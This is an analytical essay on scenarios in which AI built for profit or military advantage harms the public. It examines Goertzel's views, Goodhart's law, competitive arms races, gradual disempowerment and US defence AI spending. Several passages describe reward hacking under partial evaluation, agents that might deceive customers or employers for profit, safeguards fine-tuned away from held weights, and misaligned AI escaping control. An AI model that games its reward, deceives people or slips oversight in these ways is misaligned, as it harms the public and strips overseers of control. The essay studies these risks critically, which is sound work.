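# AI built for profit and war: dystopian scenarios of over-specialised systems and how likely they are

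## The scenario and the four claims it rests on

Over-specialised AI is artificial intelligence whose objective, training or use is so tied to one end, such as profit or military advantage, that it neglects other things people care about. Some writers fear that companies and governments will deploy it throughout the world, and that it will then run markets, workplaces and wars in ways that benefit its owners and harm most other people. This could happen even if the systems did exactly what their owners paid for.

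A recent version, Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026), describes humanity as handing control of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to algorithms with no moral capacity. That claim is too broad to test easily. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's account is more useful because he describes a mechanism, builds AI systems himself and rejects part of the dystopia.

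### The basic terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as flagging suspicious card payments. A general-purpose model does many kinds, so a family might use the same one to plan a holiday, help with homework and fix a spreadsheet. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose model that is trained on text and can reason in words. An AI agent takes actions towards a goal, with or without asking first. For example, it might find a train, fill in the form and buy the ticket.

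A system's objective is whatever developers train or instruct it to maximise. A satnav set to save time will send lorries down a village lane to save two minutes. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want, as exam marks are for learning. Philosophers of AI have long recognised the danger of optimising for only one metric. This danger is the starting point for the minimalist view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that designers should tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes.

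Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely. A video app uses a simple form of it when it tries several thumbnails and then shows more of the ones people tap. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, as when a hospital trains a general model on its own discharge letters.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a vaguer term. Goertzel uses it for a system that can generalise beyond its training roughly as well as people can. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Whether or not Astra counts as AGI, it isn't narrow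 in skill. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments in which a system must work out the goal for itself, it scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

### Goertzel's complaint

Goertzel is a mathematician who helped popularise the term AGI and has organised the field's annual research conference since 2006. In 2018 he complained that much AI was about "spying, brainwashing, or killing".

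Goertzel gave his best worked example seven years later in an interview, Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. He argued that a fully empathetic AI is not the best tool for a company whose business is getting people to click on advertisements and buy things, because the AI might realise that the customer would be better off not buying. He granted that compassionate design could still be of some use for making money or defending a country, but said it was not the most effective design for either. He also objected to developers training a system to make money and then adding guardrails, when they could have it learn from the start by doing things that help people, such as teaching and medicine.

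Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, also from 2025, warns against architectures that pursue "narrow rewards for narrow goals", such as a company's profit or a military's success. Yet he doubts the most extreme version of the scenario, in which a superintelligence, a system far above human ability, is brilliant about the world but pig-headed about its goals. He thinks this is possible in theory but sees no rational reason to expect it, because in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values.

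This puts him at odds with the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Goertzel's paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* argues against the thesis's relevance. In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he allowed that the thesis is probably true in principle, but said that what matters is which minds people will actually build. He has a mathematical argument that a suitably designed, compassionate AGI would probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself, but he admitted that he has found no comparable argument that a nasty one would become kind. His argument therefore wouldn't support his optimism if the first AGI came out of an advertising business or an arms race.

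Goertzel's practical fear is about who owns AGI. He told Digital Disruption that a rich and powerful party could build the smartest AGI available to promote its own interests above everyone else's, and could make life very unpleasant for five, ten or 20 years even if superintelligence turned out well in the end. His 2026 *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* distinguishes AI aligned to its developer ("a profit function, or a flag") from AI aligned to humanity. He thinks good intentions at the laboratory aren't enough to align AI to humanity. The customer who deploys a model decides what it is for, and anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fine-tune its safeguards away.

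In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) treats evil as a dynamic that takes hold of individuals, companies and nations when they struggle over limited resources, rather than blaming the trouble on bad people. On that account, replacing the executives would change little.

### His remedy and his stake in it

*AI beyond ChatGPT* (d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes three competing answers to AI risk: leave safety to Big Tech, open the source code, or regulate at once. Goertzel is in the open-source camp, though he thinks simply publishing a model's weights is dangerous. He proposes to run Hyperon, his own AGI framework, across many people's computers with no central owner. Hyperon combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary search, and he says people can inspect its reasoning more easily than an LLM's. Much of the system's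 value would lie in the shared network, its common memory and its cooperating agents, so a thief who copied the code would get an inferior version. The programme for his March 2026 talk (SoCal Linux Expo, 2026) adds that key upgrades would be governed through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

Goertzel himself lists three weak points. A small group might need only a brief lead in one field, such as engineered pathogens, to cause a catastrophe. A determined state could rebuild much of the network's advantage for itself. And nobody has found a way to stop rich participants from capturing the votes. His own decentralised projects give one vote per token, which he told Digital Disruption was the wrong kind of democracy for guiding an AGI's mind. He is setting up a separate network with one vote per person, though he concedes that it is worse for raising money.

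This remedy involves commercial interests. The ASI token, the cryptocurrency of the alliance to which Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET belongs, had a market value of $541 million at the time of Shapira's debate. Goertzel described a future in which professionals might pay $500 a month for an AI service and the system would convert the payments into those tokens. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he seeks capital for a new venture and commercial leaders from regulated industries, including financial services and defence. A biography at Big Think lists him as chief scientist of Aidyia Holdings, a financial prediction firm. When Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said he would turn it up because he expects to reach AGI before his rivals.

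The remedy is therefore a sales pitch as well as an argument, though that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. Goertzel says he could see that money would take over at OpenAI once the software started to work, and it is hard to see why the same wouldn't happen to a network with a traded token.

### Two versions of the dystopia

Neither of the following is a forecast. They show how the harm could come about with no villain in the story.

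In the financial version, a pension fund hands its trading to an AI agent with one instruction, to beat the market after costs. Other funds follow because savers move their money to the funds that earned more last year. The funds also own shares in lenders and employers, and they back managers who automate with the same focus on returns. A lender's model learns to favour borrowers who nearly default, since they pay late fees for years. An employer's scheduling model learns that short shifts, announced the night before, cut the wage bill. Every reported figure improves. Then prices fall, and agents trained on the same data sell the same assets within minutes of each other. The losses reach people who never chose any of these systems. A manager who objects can switch the system off, but will lose clients by doing so.

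The military version begins with two hostile states that buy software to pick out targets in drone video and sensor data. At first an officer examines every target. One side shortens the check to fire sooner, the other does the same, and soon officers approve targets by pressing a key a few seconds after a box appears on a screen. Commanders score the software on targets hit and losses avoided. The score leaves out civilian deaths, ceasefire talks and the enemy's fear of a first strike. One night the software misreads a radar fault as a launch and recommends a counterstrike. The other side's software correctly classifies the counterstrike as an attack. The two sides then exchange fire several times before either cabinet has met.

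That story doesn't involve superintelligence. Goertzel makes the same point with the example of buggy code connected to the most powerful American weapons. He also describes a worse sequel, in which rival national AGIs each have to modify themselves faster than the other to keep up.

### Three meanings of "over-specialised"

A system can be narrow in skill, objective or use. A target recogniser that can only tell tanks from buses is narrow in skill. A general assistant would be narrow in objective if it were rewarded only for sales. A broadly skilled, decently trained model would be narrow in use if an army employed it only to draw up target lists.

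People often confuse narrow skill, narrow objectives and narrow use, but their dangers differ. Narrow skill is partly a safety feature, because a system that can only recognise tanks can't plan a coup. Such systems are typically brittle, giving confident wrong answers about things absent from their training data. A narrow objective is more worrying in a system with broad skills, which has many more ways to raise its score, including some its designers never thought to forbid. Narrow use depends on the customer, so better training at the laboratory may not prevent it. A customer with a narrow use can also fine-tune the model until its objective is narrow.

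AI for the finance industry is also different from AI built for profit. A bank's fraud detector benefits customers by protecting their money, while Goertzel's advertising system is built entirely for profit but has nothing to do with banking. A study of trading algorithms is therefore evidence about one industry, and it applies to the wider profit motive only if the same mechanism operates elsewhere. Similarly, not all military AI is trained to win. Some of it does work such as scheduling ambulance repairs for an army.

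### The four claims

The scenario needs four claims to be true together.

The scenario first needs incentives that steer AI towards profit and war. Large budgets and contracts are limited evidence of this, because a company that sells cancer screening also wants a profit. Better evidence would be cases in which a developer gave up a wider benefit to win revenue or a military customer. Heavy investment in uses where the buyer and the public want the same thing would count against the claim. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, points to remarkable progress already under way in solar energy, medicine, water supply and battery storage. Goertzel himself thinks a beneficial AGI is feasible to engineer. The difficulty he described to Shapira is the political one of getting enough resources away from profit and national security.

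The second claim is that the systems become narrow in aim. This doesn't follow from the first, because a company can pursue nothing but profit and still sell an honest assistant if customers will pay for one. The direct test is to reward a model only for returns or victories and see whether it starts to ignore harms that it used to avoid. If it still avoids them, the claim is doubtful. The claim is also doubtful if buyers reject ruthless systems out of self-interest. They might, since an agent that deceives customers for money may deceive its employer too.

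The scenario also requires this narrowness to cause large-scale harm to people outside the deal. The right comparison is with human traders, lenders and officers doing the same job, who have caused crashes and massacres without software. Strong support for the claim would be harm that exceeds what people have caused in these roles and that shrinks when developers broaden the system's objective. Some damage from the AI industry has nothing to do with narrow objectives. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, regard claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse as spurious and reckless expansion in the race to build AGI as the bigger threat. They may be right, but building too many data centres would cause harm whatever objective the models had.

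Last, the harm has to persist. Signs of lock-in would include institutions that can no longer work without the systems, rivals who punish whoever stops using them, and owners rich enough to write their own rules. Successful bans, forced redesigns and new competitors would be signs against it. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that computing in the 1960s also meant large, expensive IBM mainframes, and that hobbyists later built the personal computer. Its author is not confident that this will happen again, because closed models face growing restrictions and the United States is behind on open ones. *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (Turner, 2026) describes some funding for open alternatives, from a non-profit that wants to keep AGI out of the hands of a few corporations, though $42 million is very little in this industry.

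Each claim builds on the ones before it, so moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in all four together. As an illustration, someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 0.7⁴, or about 24%, for all four. The first three alone come to 34%, and they could still mean a decade of harm before people undo it. Goertzel comes close to accepting those three. He accepts the first outright, accepts the second for AI that companies and armies build for their own ends, and expects the worst harm in the years between human-level AGI and superintelligence. His main doubt is whether the harm would last.

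### Rival futures

The scenario most closely resembles gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing them. The scenario differs more sharply from four other futures.

One alternative is broad benefit, in which well-managed AGI brings the advances in medicine, education and longevity that a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements* hopes for. Another is that AI becomes an ordinary regulated technology, useful and sometimes harmful, and the hard problems are governance and inequality, as Bryson argues. A third is misaligned general AI that escapes everyone's control, including its owners'. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, wants to prevent this by not building AGI at all, and Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, argues that conventional military frameworks could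 not contain such a system. The fourth is deliberate seizure of power, in which a ruler, a company or a small group uses obedient AI to take control, whereas the over-specialised scenario requires only that customers keep buying what works for them.

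## Theoretical arguments for and against

Nobody has observed the whole scenario, so the case for it relies on theory. The three main arguments concern what happens when a system maximises a proxy for what people want, how competition affects those who hold back, and what happens to people whom markets and governments no longer need. The logic of these arguments is mostly sound, and the disagreement is largely about their factual assumptions.

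### Proxy optimisation

Suppose a company's AI system has ten units of effort to divide between profit, which the company measures, and public benefit, which it doesn't. Each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With an even split, the total is √5 + √5, or 4.47, of which profit is 2.24. If the company rewards only profit, the system spends all ten units on it. Profit rises to √10, or 3.16, but the total falls to the same amount because public benefit is zero.

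The company's accounts show a 41% improvement, while the total has dropped by 29%. The last step, from nine units of profit effort to ten, is the most wasteful. It adds 0.16 to profit, while the public loses 1.00.

The argument assumes that effort is limited, that people care about something the score leaves out, that the system responds to the score, and that raising the score doesn't also produce enough of what the score leaves out. Only the last assumption is seriously in doubt, and it is an empirical one.

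*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a human version of this problem, in which a worker divides attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. The bonus makes the worker try harder, but it also draws attention away from tasks that earn no bonus. One of the paper's examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the exam covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to a state test to improve her rating.

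In their model, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes a flat wage is best, even when good measures of output exist. Employers often follow this pattern. For example, a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary.

This partly counts against the dystopia, since a sensible company would avoid rewarding a powerful agent for a single number. But weak bonuses protect the employer's own unmeasured interests, such as the quality of its goods and the upkeep of its machines. They protect outsiders only where their interests happen to match the employer's.

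*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI. The designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward the car for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows.

Wang and Huang (2026) give the general form of the argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many kinds of quality, and an evaluator scores only some of them. Let w be the true value of a kind of quality, r the reward the evaluator attaches to it, and λ (between 0 and 1) how strongly the score influences the agent's behaviour. The agent gives a scored quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unscored quality the weight (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that, whatever the training method, unscored qualities never get more effort than is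 ideal and usually get less.

If we add λ to the effort-split example and set w and r to 1, a system with λ = 0.5 spends eight units on profit and two on public benefit. The total is 4.24, which recovers more than four-fifths of the loss. At λ = 0.9 the total is only 3.46. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of a model's concern for other people survives training for profit, which training experiments can measure.

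Wang and Huang also expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because evaluators have to check how the tools work together. Going from ten tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. They argue that one overall judgement couldn't cover everything, because a single score gives only one dimension of feedback. But a single score that added up everything people care about would still steer effort well, so the problem is what a score leaves out.

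### From neglect to harm

In the effort-split example, the public goes without a benefit but nobody gets hurt, which is far from dystopia. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a more harmful case, in which the things people value draw on limited resources. It identifies conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely makes overall utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, the system keeps taking resources from whatever the objective omits to get more of what the objective includes. The paper also finds that people can do better if they can update the objective over time. Lasting harm therefore depends on people being unable or unwilling to correct the system, which depends on institutions as much as on AI.

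Profit has a further weakness as a target because it is a means to other things. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can wait at a useful halfway point or go on to the real goal, collect a large prize and then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The designer mistakenly rewards each step at the halfway point with a twentieth of the prize. If the prize is 100 and the ordinary state lasts 1,000 steps, going for the prize earns about 0.1 per step while waiting earns 5, so the agent waits for ever. A charity would have the same problem if it paid its fund manager according to the size of the endowment and let the manager decide when to spend it. The paper's theorem covers a case with a rare, very large prize, so it shows that a small mistake can have severe effects but not that this is usual.

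### How badly do proxies fail?

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this into the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

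*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play, because height and skill correlate imperfectly (regressional Goodhart). A lender's growth may help a town until the only borrowers left are people who can't repay (extremal). A company can book next year's sales early, which raises reported profit without helping any customer (causal). A supplier who learns what a purchasing agent rewards can fake it (adversarial). The extremal kind is especially hard to anticipate because a system may behave well for years, then change sharply as it grows more powerful.

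Strathern's version is too strong as a general rule. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure M as the goal G plus a gap ξ, so that M = G + ξ. If the gap follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. When G and ξ follow independent bell curves of equal width, half of any increase in M is on average a real gain in G, however high M goes. Goodhart's law is stronger when the gap has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that enormous gaps are more common than enormous successes. Under some such distributions, G tends to fall as M rises among the very highest scores.

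*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three outcomes of optimising a proxy for a goal. Optimisation stays useful in the benign regime, becomes useless in the weak one and does harm in the strong one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets a stricter test for the strong case, requiring the goal to fall to its minimum value as optimisation of the proxy continues.

The argument about the profit dystopia depends on whether the most profitable strategies create great value, as a cure for a common cancer would, or extract it, as a cornered market or a well-hidden fraud does. Profit is a benign proxy if a very capable system searching for it mostly finds strategies that create value, and a harmful one if it mostly finds strategies that extract it. No theorem can settle which it would find, and the answer probably depends on how well governments enforce the law.

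### Profit also rewards serving customers

Most companies make money by selling people things they want, so effort spent on profit usually benefits the public too. Suppose, in the effort-split example, that each unit spent on profit does as much for the public as half a unit spent on the public directly. Putting all ten units into profit then gives a public benefit of √5 and a total of 5.40, the highest of any split. Wang and Huang accept that this kind of overlap weakens the distortion but expect some to persist. In this example, the distortion disappears once each unit spent on profit does as much for the public as about 0.38 units spent directly.

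But if each unit spent on profit does half a unit of damage to outsiders, the all-profit total is 3.16 − 5, or −1.84, while the even split still comes to 1.97. The customer objection therefore works for some businesses, such as a company that sells reliable washing machines, but not for others, such as a lender that depends on late fees.

It also assumes that customers notice bad treatment and can go elsewhere. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini doubts that this is enough. He points to banks that send callers through ten levels of automated menus before they reach a person. Callers get worse service, but the menus are cheaper, and at least some callers find their answer or give up.

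The objection is even weaker for war, because the people being attacked aren't customers. An army has other reasons to spare enemy civilians, including the law, its allies and the hope of a settlement. Those reasons don't affect software scored on targets hit unless somebody adds them.

### Narrow agents in small worlds

Another objection is that AI systems do have narrow objectives, but that this does not make them very dangerous. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, who picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. That theory works best in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where it is always possible to think through the options before acting. In a large world, people have to leave some decisions until they arise. Naudé argues that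 AI agents are very smart but built for very simple situations, and that they therefore pose little threat of escaping control or taking over. He described existential risk from AI as science fiction.

This is a fair point about a target recogniser or a card-fraud detector, but it no longer describes AI in general well. Naudé was writing about the narrow systems of 2022, and he accepted that misalignment would become a real problem if AI became general. GPT-6 Astra can work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment for itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is confined to a small world.

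Even in 2022, the argument was about takeover, which the over-specialised scenario doesn't require. Naudé's equations show why. The textbook agent chooses the action L that maximises its expected utility, E[U(L)]. An agent that took account of the costs to other people, C(L), would instead maximise E[U(L) − C(L)]. Keeping an agent in a small world doesn't add C(L) to its objective. A loan-pricing model limited to the data in its spreadsheet could still ruin borrowers. Naudé grants that safety problems of this sort remain.

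### Competitive selection

The argument from competitive selection is that companies and armies may have little choice about pursuing narrow objectives. A system that acts with fewer checks is faster or cheaper, so whoever uses it gains on rivals, and those who fall behind lose customers or wars. Over time, most of the survivors are those who restrained their systems least, whatever anyone wanted at the start.

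Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make this case for both armies and companies. They imagine military leaders who believe that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, but that refusing carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation would remove the risk of defeat, it makes sense to any leader who thinks extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as losing. But if both sides automate, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of extinction rises to 19%, assuming their risks are independent. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show how two governments acting rationally could reach a result that neither wanted.

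Speed makes this worse. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, AI speeds up combat until people can't keep up, which becomes the reason to give AI more of the decisions. An officer who insists on checking each target may judge the targets correctly but lose the battle because checking takes too long.

Their corporate examples are less dramatic. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a dangerously placed petrol tank. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in 2023, an executive wrote internally that worrying about things the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". Carlini expects companies to replace staff with AI even where people would do the job better, because software doesn't ask for a raise or object to immoral instructions.

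The strength of the competitive pressure is an empirical question. Removing a human check may save little time, or it may cause mistakes that outweigh the time saved. Competitors that fall behind may also take decades to disappear. A company with a near-monopoly or a country with friendly neighbours is under less pressure to abandon its scruples. Actual spending and contracts are better evidence of the pressure than hypothetical examples.

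Another objection is that competition doesn't necessarily favour narrow systems. If customers avoid systems that cheat them, and allies avoid armies that bomb carelessly, competition could favour more trustworthy systems. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that competition between companies can produce more useful products. The argument from competition supports the dystopian scenario only where the people harmed can't punish whoever harms them.

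### Can rivals agree on limits?

Governments and companies that foresee a destructive arms race might agree to avoid it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a race benefits nobody, so it would be rational for everyone to cooperate. But each side does even better if it cheats while the other keeps the agreement. Economists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can solve the dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A side that cheats gets 5 for one year, after which the other side notices and both race from then on. Cheating therefore gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. Both sides will keep the agreement if they value next year at least half as much as this one.

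A treaty upheld by the threat of retaliation works only if each side can notice cheating quickly and still respond. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but it is much harder to tell whether a drone's software still requires an officer's approval. The threat also fails if one year of cheating wins the whole contest, because the loser can no longer retaliate. People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive lead therefore have a coherent reason to be pessimistic about treaties. People who expect several powers to stay roughly level have more grounds for hope. Some weapons, including biological ones, do carry a lasting taboo, though some states still break it.

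Companies can escape a competitive race more easily than states can, because a government can impose the same rule on every company. A lender that must explain every refusal is at no disadvantage if its competitors must do the same. But companies can lobby against such rules, and a government may hesitate to slow its own industry while a foreign one advances. The corporate race may therefore be no easier to control than the race between states.

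### Gradual disempowerment

According to the customer objection, profit serves people because people are customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this arrangement. Thousands of strangers help grow, ship and brew your coffee, mostly out of self-interest, because you can pay for it. You can pay mainly because you can do useful work. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink and companies have less reason to provide what most people want.

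States also depend on people to pay taxes, run the government and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public education and political rights to this dependence. Even a dictator needs police who obey orders. The dependence is weaker in rentier states, which live on oil or similar income more than on taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens may take less part in politics. AI could put many more governments in that position. Carlini reckons that an autocrat often has to keep perhaps 10% to 20% of the population content, and thinks AI workers could cut this to a tiny fraction.

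The argument has three main premises, all empirical. The first is that markets and states serve people largely because they need them. The second is that AI will reduce that need across nearly all kinds of work, so displaced workers can't simply move to new jobs as they did after earlier inventions. The third, probably the weakest, is that deliberate controls such as votes and boycotts won't make up for the loss. Norway has collected oil money for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. But Norway also still taxes and employs its citizens, so it is only a partial test.

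Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds would keep people fed, but would also make them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but lose their say, from a severe one, in which people can't afford land, energy or food. The severe outcome is more speculative and would require many more things to go wrong.

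All of this could happen without any AI system being narrow or disobedient, because each could follow its instructions while the overall result drifted away from what people want. The argument therefore doesn't show that AI will become narrow in aim. It bears on whether harm would last, since people whom nobody needs have little bargaining power to reverse it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that everyday use could also cause drift. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, even though their results drift from human values, more and more important work will drift too.

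### Would people put up with it?

The sociological counterargument is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that slows them down. People have seldom accepted disruptive technology without resistance, yet these scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

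Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States leaves much more to the market. He expects all three to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. The mere expectation of superhuman AI could provoke enough conflict to redirect AI development before superhuman AI arrives, an event he calls a social singularity.

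This is a serious correction to any forecast of smooth decline, but less clearly a reason for optimism. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, that today's protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. He describes a possible bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs depend on the industry and who would defend it.

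Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect, but Jedlička is right that they give the possibility of conflict little space. Much depends on whether people resist while their work is still needed, since a strike after that would put very little pressure on anyone. Hollywood's writers could strike for protection against AI in 2023 because the studios still needed their scripts.

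## Where the money and the contracts go

Spending figures show how strongly profit and war each influence AI development. Contracts and company policies are better evidence of what people will give up for profit or war.

### Military spending

There is no official total for US military spending on AI. Intelligence agencies classify part of their spending, and AI is often one component of a larger purchase, such as a drone. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) compiled a partial account from public records for the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank and advocacy group that wants tighter rules on military AI.

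The clearest annual figure for military AI spending is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026, about 1.3% of a $1 trillion defence budget. It is a rough measure, because it includes whole drones and weapons as well as their software, but leaves out AI in other weapons, in surveillance and in office work.

Toh and Ayoub also cite forecasts that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion. A Brennan Center explainer describes this as money allocated since 2016, which overstates the evidence, since many of the contracts only set a maximum. In 2018, for example, the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft never delivered an effective prototype, and the Army later passed the contract to another company. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $75 billion over ten years, that would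 be $7.5 billion a year, less than 1% of its current budget.

Traditional arms makers still get most of the money. In 2025 Lockheed Martin earned about 42 times as much from defence contracts as Palantir (data-analysis software) and Anduril (AI-guided drones) combined. But the newcomers are growing fast. Anduril's defence revenue typically rose by 143% a year between 2016 and 2025, and Palantir's by 54%. In February 2026 investors valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than four of the five biggest defence contractors.

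Even Palantir doesn't rely solely on military contracts. On his personal website, Philipp Dubach puts its 2025 revenue at $4.48 billion, with 53.7% from governments. Its $903 million from US defence contracts would be about a fifth of the total.

### Private investment

Private investment is far larger than all of these sums. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, plans in its AI strategy to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. Even $200 billion would be 15 times the Pentagon's request for autonomy.

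The best-known AI companies have earned little from the military by comparison. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes July 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million.

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures may exaggerate the American lead, because the Chinese state also finances AI companies. China publishes its total defence budget but not the share spent on AI, so nobody can reliably compare the two militaries' AI spending from official figures.

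| Item | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US defence budget | $1 trillion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Private AI investment, United States | $109 billion | 2024 |
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | Defence contracts, fiscal year 2025 |
| Pentagon request for autonomy | $13.4 billion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Private AI investment, China | $9 billion | 2024 |
| Anduril | $912 million | Defence contracts, fiscal year 2025 |
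| Palantir | $903 million | Defence contracts, fiscal year 2025 |
| Each AI company's prototype contract | Up to $200 million | Maximum value, signed July 2025 |

Profit is therefore a much stronger incentive than war, at least in the United States. Banks and investment funds already use AI, but most investors are betting on general-purpose models they hope everyone will buy.

Changes in company policy are more worrying. Until 2024 OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses. In 2025 Google dropped its own ban on using AI for surveillance or for technology whose main purpose is to injure people. According to Tech Policy Press' *Booming Military Spending on AI Is a Windfall for Tech*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all announced partnerships with defence technology companies within six weeks of Donald Trump's election victory in 2024. These changes are what the first claim predicts, and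 they happened while military contracts were still a small part of the business, though some executives may sincerely have decided that democracies needed better weapons.

Defence companies also spend money on lobbying to keep winning contracts. In 2025 Palantir spent $4.4 million, roughly double its 2020 figure, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, roughly triple its own. Lockheed spent more than both combined, at $11.7 million. A former senior director at Anduril now oversees the Army's business operations and acquisition strategy, and has promised to stay out of most decisions that affect Anduril.

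### The push for speed

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued the AI strategy on 9 January 2026. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to put new frontier models (the most capable available) into use within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, including rules on testing and contracting.

The strategy has seven lead projects. One will develop AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Others give staff AI for ordinary office work.

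Hegseth also told officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two measures, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose money. A commander who wants a bigger budget therefore has a reason to use AI even where it isn't the best tool, which is the same problem as paying teachers by test scores. Effects on missions could include avoiding civilian deaths, but Hegseth doesn't ask anyone to count those deaths. Toh and Ayoub say the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians.

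Hegseth's justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. If that's what he meant, he was accepting some error in what military AI pursues in order to move faster. The military leaders in Hendrycks's thought experiment reasoned much the same way.

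Trump reinforced the policy on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and required the military to deploy new models within a month. It also made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. But it put no office in charge of assurance and directed no money to it.

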